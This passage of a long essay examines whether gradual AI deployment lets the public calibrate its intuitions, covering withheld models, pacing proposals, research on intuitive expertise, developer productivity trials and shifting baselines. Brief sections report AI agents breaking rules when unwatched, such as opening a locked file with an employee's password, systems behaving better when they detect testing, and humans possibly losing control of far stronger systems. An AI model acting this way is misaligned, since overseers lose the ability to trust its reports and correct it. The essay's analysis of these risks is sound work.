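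In 2025, OpenAI described its release of GPT-2 as outsized caution left over from the view that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later headed policy research at the company, disputed this. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one. He said no part of the plan assumed a leap to AGI. He also thought OpenAI was now treating caution as alarmism unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

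The 2019 record supports Brundage, though he was defending his own work, since he co-wrote the technical report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI's reasons at the time concerned disinformation and the difficulty of detecting it, and it said its partners' findings could still change the schedule.

If he is right, gradual release can mean that a few chosen partners study the best system for months while everyone else gets a smaller one. That may be good safety policy, but it weakens premise 3. The releases also reached few people. Anyone could try GPT-2 on a website called Talk to Transformer from 2019, yet ChatGPT still surprised the public in 2022.

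Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often, with minor changes each time. He doubted that OpenAI could keep to this, because some of its systems might differ significantly from those it had already deployed.

### Models that stay inside

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a clear recent case of a generation of AI that the public did not get to use. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. Willison (2026) reported that day that Anthropic considered the model so good at cybersecurity research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain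 critical software. The partners and these other organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and it had already found thousands of flaws.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old, and Anthropic described it in a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling. The public could read about Mythos Preview but not use it. Mowshowitz thought the public record might suggest a step change with this model. If there was one, most people did not experience it when it happened.

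Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI's 2025 safety document had anticipated such limits and raised the possibility of releasing technologies that an AI had developed instead of the AI itself. People might then take a new drug or install a safer browser without ever using the AI that designed it.

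By late November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies should release their best models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Worried employees may be more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, but six days later *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

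Each of these restrictions may be sensible. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, warned in Nolan's article that gradual rollouts can expose the world to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them. But the restrictions also mean that the more dangerous an ability is, the later the public is likely to encounter it. The Moorean is judging dangerous abilities, so the models on sale are a biased sample. If the laboratories were three months ahead, someone who understood every public model perfectly would still be about one doubling behind at the recent pace.

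This lag isn't necessarily disastrous. Restricted abilities tend to spread, as Anthropic predicted Mythos Preview's would. People can also allow for a steady lag, as long as companies keep disclosing how far ahead they are.

### A week of warnings about encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

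*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week the public had already been through. On Monday, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the quantum-resistant standards themselves, a separate finding from those in Saturday's statement. Independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades. The same day, it and other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged, and cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. By Saturday, a US official was assuring people that they didn't need to hoard food.

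People had no direct experience with the systems, so they could as easily overestimate the danger as underestimate it. A Moorean could fairly cite the talk of hoarding food as a reason to distrust alarm, but intuitions formed on public chatbots were no better a guide to what the unreleased models had found.

Outside experts had been better placed that summer, when cryptographers could at least examine a model's work without having the model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results that Anthropic researchers had obtained with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how far outsiders could check them. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the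 scheme, so Anthropic could send anyone the code. The AES result is harder to check, because even a computer-verified proof needs human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

The companies published neither their methods nor the exact dates of the December discoveries. Withholding this information protects people who still rely on the weak algorithms, but it also prevents outsiders from working out whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew over several models. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. A customer who requests such help will probably be refused, which is poor evidence of what the model could do without the safeguards.

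### Progress that users do not notice

People can have the newest model and still miss what is new about it. Lovely's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* argued at the start of 2025 that AI was improving fastest at tasks most people never give it, such as answering postgraduate science questions. The best score on a test of fixing real software bugs had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Many mainstream news sites did not mention OpenAI's o3, the model that achieved that score, and some ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. Meanwhile, users kept seeing chatbots fail to count the letters in "strawberry".

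This happens because everyday tasks can only be done so well. An AI that already writes a good thank-you letter can't write a much better one, so a person who uses it for letters and recipes will find successive models nearly identical. They would have encountered every generation, as premise 3 requires, without learning how the generations differ. Lovely worried that policymakers would dismiss AI progress for the same reason.

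His complaint about the press is out of date, since AI results now make news quickly. But many of the most striking results come from systems that readers cannot use. Clark reported in *Import AI 467* that an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Readers of such news can correct their view of how good AI is at mathematics, but they get no practice predicting how the system will handle their own tasks.

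Surveys of how many people have used AI do not measure how many have meaningfully encountered each new generation, because they count anyone who has tried a free chatbot. To estimate that, researchers would need to know which models people use and what they use them for.

### Whether experts' experience is enough

A defender of gradual deployment can answer that the public does not need to encounter every model, because officials, security specialists and independent evaluators make the decisions or advise those who do. Restricted releases still reach these people. The US government knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did. The Glasswing partners learned what Mythos Preview could do by running it on their own software. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as its employees and can judge its safety practices.

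This is a good defence of restricted release, but a small group learns less than a large one. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reviews two years of selling access to the company's models and concludes that deployment taught it far more about safety than research alone could have. Misuse often took different forms from the ones OpenAI feared most. Chosen partners with a particular job to do will probably miss some of the surprises that thousands of members of the public would find.

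The defence also changes the argument, because the Moorean reply rests on the listener's own sense of what is plausible. If only insiders' intuitions are up to date, an accountant who uses a free chatbot has to rely on what insiders report, and many of them are worried. Examples include Mills's sources and the well over a thousand AI company employees who signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. Both groups are self-selected, and plenty of people in the industry are calmer. Even so, a Moorean who defers to the people with the most exposure cannot cite their experience as a reason to ignore the danger, since many of them are warning about it.

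### Choosing a slower schedule

Developers and governments could also make premise 3 true by scheduling releases so that people have time with each model before the next arrives. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories included the chief scientists and co-founders of leading AI companies, warned that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the work. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, comments that society may want more time to adapt to each increase in AI intelligence.

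According to the letter, nobody can choose such a schedule yet because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wrote that the world also lacked the technical and governance tools to slow all frontier AI development together. OpenAI had suggested in June that an international organisation should eventually make a coordinated slowdown possible.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation requiring a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency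 could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, one after another, without human understanding. He still opposes a general pause.

As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months.

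The real delay would probably be shorter than that sum, because during each wait researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, so his estimates are not an independent check on Gould and Bostock's, and he warns that his are very uncertain.

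Anthropic is also delaying its next model. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "a six-week delay is very substantial". Six weeks may be substantial for a company racing its competitors, but Lifland's model suggests that delaying a training run by that long, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

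Amodei's waiting period restricts how a company uses a model internally, so whether it supports premise 3 depends on whether the company releases the model during the wait. If the company released it on the first day, customers would have it for two or three months before the company used it to help build its successor, which is roughly the order of events the gradual-arrival reply relies on. If the company kept the model private, the wait would help only its staff, its evaluators and any officials with access.

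For those insiders, 60 to 90 days of daily work is a reasonable time to learn what a model does well and badly. But it is short compared with the roughly nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2, a far weaker system, in full. Six months into that release, OpenAI's partners had only preliminary results. For members of the public who revise their picture of AI twice a year, two or three waiting periods could pass between revisions.

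Legislators move even more slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A 90-day wait would give a legislature time to hold a hearing about a new model, but rarely enough time to pass a law in response.

A fixed waiting period also ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. The power to lengthen the wait could bring Amodei's proposal closer to the standard of Scott Alexander's sincere gradualist, who waits for society to adapt. The agency could ask outside evaluators to predict how a new model will perform on tasks they have not yet given it, and extend the wait until their predictions are accurate. This would be evidence that the evaluators' judgment had caught up with the model, though the public's might still be far behind.

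## What users can learn from the systems they have

Amodei's waiting period would give some people two or three months with each new model. What they learn in that time depends on whether the model's behaviour ever shows them that they have misjudged it. A person who uses a chatbot daily for a year without finding out which of its answers were wrong gets almost no correction. Premise 4, that experience with each generation gives people informative feedback, is true of some judgments about AI, such as whether a piece of code works. But users get no feedback on the judgment that the Moorean reply depends on.

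### When practice makes intuition reliable

Psychologists have a fairly settled view of when to trust a practised person's gut feeling. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set it out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, and Kahneman had spent decades showing how often intuitive judgments go wrong. They had expected to disagree, but both concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. It develops only in a regular environment, where some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and only through long practice there with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

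Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet these conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. People can also learn from a regularity that doesn't hold every time. Luck decides many hands of poker, but good bets win more often over time, so players can learn to recognise them. Stock pickers and people who forecast political events years ahead have no such regularity to learn from, however long they practise.

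People cannot tell from how certain they feel whether the conditions for reliable intuition have been met. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt no less certain. "That could never happen" may therefore feel just as certain about superhuman AI as about a neighbour driving from London to Edinburgh in three hours.

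*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) compares professions by calibration. Weather forecasters are almost perfectly calibrated, whereas people in other studies who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 70% of the time. Forecasters make predictions daily and learn the outcome within a day, while political pundits may wait years for outcomes that people can still dispute.

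Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more exact by comparing the situation people learn in with the situation they apply the lesson to. The two match in a kind environment, apart from chance differences, but differ systematically in a wicked one, so even a great deal of experience may not help. Their example is a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid, and whose predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

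Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn used the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them less attention. They do tip badly, so each evening seems to confirm his skill. He could test his guesses by serving some of these customers well, but nothing in his experience suggests that he needs to.

Every check the waiter has on his guess is affected by the guess itself. In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins used this kind of problem to object to relying on intuition in general. He argued that nobody can calibrate an instrument without some independent access to what it measures. People who doubted that Galileo had seen mountains on the moon could point his telescope at a mountain on Earth and compare the image with the mountain itself. Cummins thought that philosophers' intuitions usually have no such check, and that where one exists, people no longer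 need the intuition. The last point is too strong for everyday life. If blood tests have confirmed a nurse's hunches for years, she can act on her next hunch before the test comes back, though she needed the tests to learn that her hunches were reliable.

### Four judgments about AI

People can be good at one kind of judgment in a field and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Their example is auditors who handle figures for unpaid invoices well but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, someone's intuitions about AI can be good in one respect and poor in another. The table compares four judgments by the feedback an ordinary user could get on each.

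| Judgment | What would check it | When the check comes | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| This answer is correct | Looking it up or running the code | Minutes later, if the user bothers | Many a week |
| This tool saves me time | Doing comparable work without it | Rarely, and only by arrangement | A few |
| The system behaves the same when nobody is watching | Records of what it did unobserved | Months later, in reports by developers | None that the user sees |
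| People could correct a far stronger system | Trying to correct one | After somebody has built it | Perhaps one |

### Whether an answer is correct

Users get their best feedback when judging what current systems can do. A programmer can run the code a chatbot writes, and a student can look up a date it gives. After a few hundred such checks, a user may know that the chatbot summarises long documents well but often gets page references wrong. This is the kind of calibration that gradual deployment is supposed to produce.

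Users get this feedback only if they keep checking. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed a group of developers over time and found that their checking habits had changed in both directions. One said they had checked facts much more carefully six months earlier. Another was spending more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and easy to maintain. The first developer may have been right to relax, because the tools had improved. But people who stop checking no longer see the evidence that would show whether relaxing was a mistake.

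*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a mathematical model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because they verify selectively and experiment too little. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy only when she suspects cancer. She never finds out whether the machine was right when she overruled its warning, or whether she and the machine both missed a cancer.

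As AI systems improve, their failures become rarer, which makes it harder for users to learn how often they fail. If a system makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 answers, a user who checks 200 of them has an 82% chance of finding none. A user who finds none cannot distinguish this system from one that makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 answers.

Everyday use can also make people underestimate AI. Hogarth and colleagues point out that managers notice when employees fall short but seldom see how much more an employee could have done. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar problem for shop managers. A manager with unsold stock knows exactly how far she overestimated demand, but one who sells out does not know how many more customers would have bought. Over time managers come to underestimate demand, even when they have training and are paid to be accurate. Similarly, people who ask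 an AI only for letters and recipes don't find out what else it could do.

### What people do with clear feedback

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that offered nearly ideal conditions for learning about an AI. Each of 240 people did ten rounds of each of three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In every round they saw an AI's answer, decided whether to rely on it, and learned whether it was correct. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be correct in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of the 7,200 rounds, and it moved by less than five points in 76.4%.

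Biswas and colleagues warn that people's beliefs may change even when their ratings don't. People may change their minds too slightly to move the slider, round to a familiar number, or get tired of answering. Arithmetic supports this caution when the expected change is small. The researchers compared people with a standard Bayesian rule, which treats a person's starting view as if it came from a number of answers they had already seen. Suppose someone starts at 80% and holds that view as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, eight of them correct. One more correct answer should raise their estimate to 9/11, or 82%, and few people would bother to move a slider two points. One wrong answer should lower it to 8/11, or 73%, which is harder to ignore. If seven of the ten answers in a task were wrong, the estimate should end at 11/20, or 55%, and someone still at 80% would clearly have failed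 to learn.

The results also give some support to premise 4. The further an outcome was from what people expected, the more likely they were to change their rating, and when they did, they tended to move it in the direction the outcome pointed. Measured against the Bayesian rule, the changes had a slope of about 0.49 across all ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.95 among the ratings that moved. The higher figure overstates how well people updated, because it leaves out every rating that should have moved and did not.

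This experiment gives a rough value for *k*, the fraction of people's error that remains after experience with a system. People who changed their rating at least once during the experiment began a task about 30.5 points from the AI's true accuracy and ended it about 21.1 points away, so 69% of their error remained after ten rounds of clear feedback. If each new generation added ten points of error, as in the earlier example, their error would settle at about 22 points. People who never changed their rating stayed 29.5 points off, although the outcomes they saw were just as surprising. Their *k* is 1, so each new generation would add to their error.

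People might learn more from months of real use than the participants did in ten rounds, but nobody tells an ordinary user after each answer whether it was right. The participants were also judging how often an AI answered correctly, which is one of the easiest things to learn about an AI.

### Whether the tool saves time

People who use AI at work usually have a firm opinion about how much faster it makes them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, that tested such opinions. The trial paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated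 coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers expecting 38%.

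The developers had recorded their own times for every job, so they had the data that contradicted what they believed. But each developer did only about 15 jobs, seven or eight of them with AI, and did no job both ways. One awkward bug can take longer than three easy ones, and that much variation makes a 19% difference hard to see. Becker and colleagues could detect it because they randomly assigned jobs to be done with or without AI, combined the results from all 16 developers and adjusted for the difficulty of each job. Cummins asked for this sort of independent check, and almost nobody who uses AI at work has one.

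The trial covered one unusual setting. The developers knew their projects very well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The projects were large and mature, with high standards. Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail to help the same developers.

A follow-up suggests that later models did help. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings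 were probably larger than its estimates.

METR couldn't properly measure how much AI helps developers because they no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The lower pay, $50 an hour, probably also put people off. People who always use AI can't compare their work with and without it, so those who rely on it most have the least evidence about how much it helps.

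The returning developers' measured saving of 18% is close to the 20% they had wrongly claimed after the first trial. If the estimate is right, a developer who learned nothing in between and still believed the saving was about 20% would have been well calibrated by the end of 2025, because the tools had improved enough to make that belief roughly true. Observers could easily attribute the developer's accuracy to experience.

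Opinions have since become more enthusiastic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was not representative, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

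METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the first trial and corrected for it, though they may have corrected too much or do different work. If METR is right, reading the result of a controlled experiment improved their judgment more than daily use of the tools improved other people's. This supports the case for releasing AI gradually, since researchers can only run such trials on systems that people have. It supports the gradual-arrival reply less, because the correction came from a measurement that contradicted users' intuition.

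Researchers can still compare one model with another when nobody will work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a piece of AI training code run faster, some with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. An ordinary user could not have worked this out, because people normally change what they use AI for when they switch to a new model.

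### How a system behaves when nobody is watching

A firm that lets an AI agent process invoices overnight and checks the accounts in the morning may see the same accounts whether the agent followed the rules or used an employee's password to open a locked file. Watching the agent work would show users only how it behaves when watched, so they have no direct experience of how it behaves unwatched. In the terms that Hogarth and colleagues use, the cases people learn from do not overlap with the cases they want to judge.

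Other people can supply some of the missing evidence. By mid-October 2026, according to *Fortune*, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These cases gave people good reason to believe that AI agents break rules outside artificial experiments, and such informative feedback from deployed systems supports premise 4. But it reached the public months late, and it could include only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish. The 19 cases could be nearly all the misbehaviour there was or a tiny share of it, so readers couldn't tell how often agents misbehave.

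Users can test AI systems deliberately, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that the systems typically detect when someone is testing them and behave better as a result, so good behaviour in a test is less informative.

### Whether people could correct a far stronger system

The Moorean reply rests mainly on this judgment, since the Moorean finds it not credible that people could lose control. Nobody has tried to correct a system far more capable than people, so nobody's sense of what is credible here has been trained by experience as a nurse's has.

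People have experience correcting weaker AI systems. Developers retrain a chatbot that insults its users, and an office manager switches off an agent that has sent the wrong emails. Each success makes people more confident of the next. Hogarth and colleagues class predictions beyond the range of past data as wicked, because the past data lack the cases being predicted. They add that people tend by default to assume that new cases will resemble old ones. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports have lost some of their heat protection. The firefighters have real experience but have had no chance to learn how that building will behave.

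A defender could answer that the environment changes in a regular way. Hogarth and colleagues allow that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. If systems become harder to correct at a steady rate as they improve, people who live through several generations might see the trend. The defender would then need to show that lessons carry over from one version to the next (premise 6). Even a clear trend among systems weaker than people would include no examples of systems stronger than people.

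The outcome may also be irreversible. Larrick and Feiler compare ideal learning conditions to a video game, in which a player who misjudges a jump can start again and soon try it a hundred times. They note that everyday life often allows only one try at a big decision. Gradual release gives people many attempts with weaker systems, as OpenAI intended. But if losing control of a far stronger system were permanent, the first clear proof that people couldn't correct it would come too late to use.

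A single trial is weak evidence about calibration, even when it goes well. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 30%, and no catastrophe follows. The first person will feel vindicated, but the second also gave a good outcome a 70% chance. Observers would need many comparable cases to tell who was better calibrated, and there may be only one.

All of this applies equally to people who feel certain that AI will destroy humanity, since experience has trained their dread no more than the Moorean's disbelief. A Moorean could point out that past predictions of the end of the world have all failed, which is a good reason for caution about new ones. But that is an argument rather than an intuition, and critics can dispute its premise that the prediction about AI belongs with the earlier ones.

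Practice with artificial cases could fill part of the gap. Hogarth and colleagues report that people who usually get probability problems wrong became quite accurate after experiencing simulated outcomes. Pilots rehearse emergencies in flight simulators. AI developers could likewise have non-specialists supervise a model on specialist work, have specialists mark the results, and repeat this until the supervisors learn when they are being fooled. Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why, needs no outcomes. These methods are worth using, but each depends on a guess about how the real case would go. Flight simulators are accurate because engineers have measured how real aircraft fly, but nobody has yet measured how a far stronger AI would respond to correction.

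Larrick and Feiler's strongest reason for optimism is that groups can learn from mistakes that kill the individuals who make them. People learned which mushrooms were poisonous because some ate them and onlookers remembered. This way of learning would fail for a mistake that left no onlookers, which is the kind at issue in the argument about superhuman AI.

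## Learning versus getting used to it

Someone who found ChatGPT unsettling in 2022 may now calmly use a far more capable system every day. They may have learned that their first reaction was exaggerated, or they may have had it so often that it wore off. Premise 5, that exposure corrects people's judgment and does not merely dull it, holds only if most of the calm comes from learning. People can't tell which happened by introspection, because both kinds of calm feel the same.

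### Two ways to grow calm

Habituation is a weaker reaction after repeated exposure, whether or not judgment has become more accurate. A family that moves next to a railway wakes at every night train at first and sleeps through them all within two months, without learning anything about trains. Another family hears its new boiler bang at night and learns from an engineer that the pipes expand as they warm. That family also sleeps through the noise, but it now knows which noises are harmless.

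Calibration is about predictions, so checking people's predictions against outcomes can show whether they have learned or only got used to AI. Suppose two colleagues who are nervous about AI each list ten things they expect it to do by December, and give each one a 90% chance. Six of each person's ten happen. A common way to score forecasts is to average the squared gaps between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Both colleagues score 0.33. The next year, both say they feel much less worried. They each list ten new things, and again six happen. One colleague now gives each item a 60% chance and scores 0.24, while the other still says 90% and scores 0.33. Only the colleague who came down to 60% has learned anything, even though both feel less worried.

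Few people keep such lists. The test also covers only events that happen soon enough to score, so it can't show whether anyone is right to be calm about superhuman AI. It can still show whether people have been learning from exposure, which is the only claim in premise 5.

A shifting baseline is a change in what people consider normal, so that a departure from the original state no longer stands out. The idea comes from fisheries, where each generation tends to treat the fish stocks of its own youth as natural. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages see environmental change. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older people remembered a better environment or noticed more decline. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted species than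 the oldest did. The review counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance, and some older people may remember the past as richer than it was. Still, the pattern appeared in rich and poor countries and for many kinds of environmental change.

A person with a shifted baseline can be well calibrated about the near future. A young fisher who thinks ten fish is a normal catch will predict tomorrow's catch better than a grandfather who expects thirty, but won't know how far the stock has fallen. Similarly, someone who adjusts to each new AI model may predict the next one fairly well but forget that they once called today's model impossible. That memory would be their best evidence of how far to trust their judgments about what is impossible, and the Moorean reply depends on those judgments.

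### Weather that people stop mentioning

Climate researchers have measured how quickly people's sense of normal weather can shift. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the posts about weather in each county each week and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. Because some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since then, they could compare people who had lived with unusual temperatures for years with people who were new to them.

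People commented more on unusual weather, but only while it was new to them. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than the old average drew extra comments at first, but none once a county had been that cold for more than five years in a row. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster in humid places, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues concluded that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and that years two to four count most.

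People had stopped remarking on weather that continued to make them unhappy. Moore and colleagues used software to score the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still made these posts gloomier after five to ten years of exposure. If people had stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners or warmer coats, this effect should have faded.

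A moving baseline can hide a large change. If the temperature rises by *r* degrees a year, and people compare each year with memories that are on average *m* years old, every year seems *r* × *m* degrees warmer than normal. With invented but plausible values of 0.05 degrees and four years, the difference is 0.2 degrees whether the country has warmed by one degree in total or by four, and nobody would notice it. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to projections for a century of high emissions and found that temperatures would stay only slightly above what people had come to expect. In 26% of years the weather would seem cooler than normal.

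The researchers studied only average temperatures, and they suggest that people may get used to floods, storms and wildfires less easily. People who stop talking about warm weather may also still believe in climate change. In a preliminary check, this belief was related to how a county's recent weather compared with the shifting baseline, even after accounting for longer-term warming, but the researchers said this needed more work.

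### The same trend in two graphs

People can also react differently to a change depending on whether they see it as gradual. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments with 799 people. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the work, explains that it began partly with a lake in Princeton, New Jersey, that had stopped freezing over, so residents could no longer skate on it. The researchers invented a town and showed each participant a graph of either its winter temperatures over the years or whether its lake had frozen each winter. They generated the two sets of data with equally strong trends.

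Participants who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. The result held when the researchers used real data. The groups' average ratings differed by 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

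In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw the lake record were more likely to report an abrupt change in the pattern, and they agreed more on when it happened. The researchers call this an "illusion" of sudden shifts, since the underlying change was gradual. They want to use such graphs to overcome apathy about climate change. But the experiments don't show which group judged the town's situation more accurately. The temperature group may have been too relaxed, the lake group too alarmed, or both.

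News about AI comes in both forms. METR's time horizon is a rising curve, like the temperature graph, while "AI passes the bar exam" resembles the first winter without ice. Someone who follows the headlines may see sudden leaps where a daily user sees slow improvement, and either could be wrong about the pace. Gradual deployment deliberately gives users the smoother view. Altman's remark that AI and surprise don't go well together is sensible advice for avoiding panic, but surprise is also how people learn that their expectations were wrong.

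### How far the climate findings apply to AI

A frog in slowly heated water climbs out when it gets uncomfortable, because frogs control their body temperature by moving. The story that it stays until it boils to death, which people often tell to warn about gradual dangers, is false. Moore and colleagues and the graph researchers use the story only as a metaphor, and their evidence about people doesn't depend on it.

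AI differs from the climate in ways that should make change easier to notice. It changes much faster: at METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would grow nearly fifty-fold in two years, so someone whose idea of normal AI was that old would find it hard to mistake the change for ordinary variation. Companies also give each new model a name and a release date, while the climate changes without such markers. And users can reread old chats and compare the answers with today's, but they can't experience past weather again.

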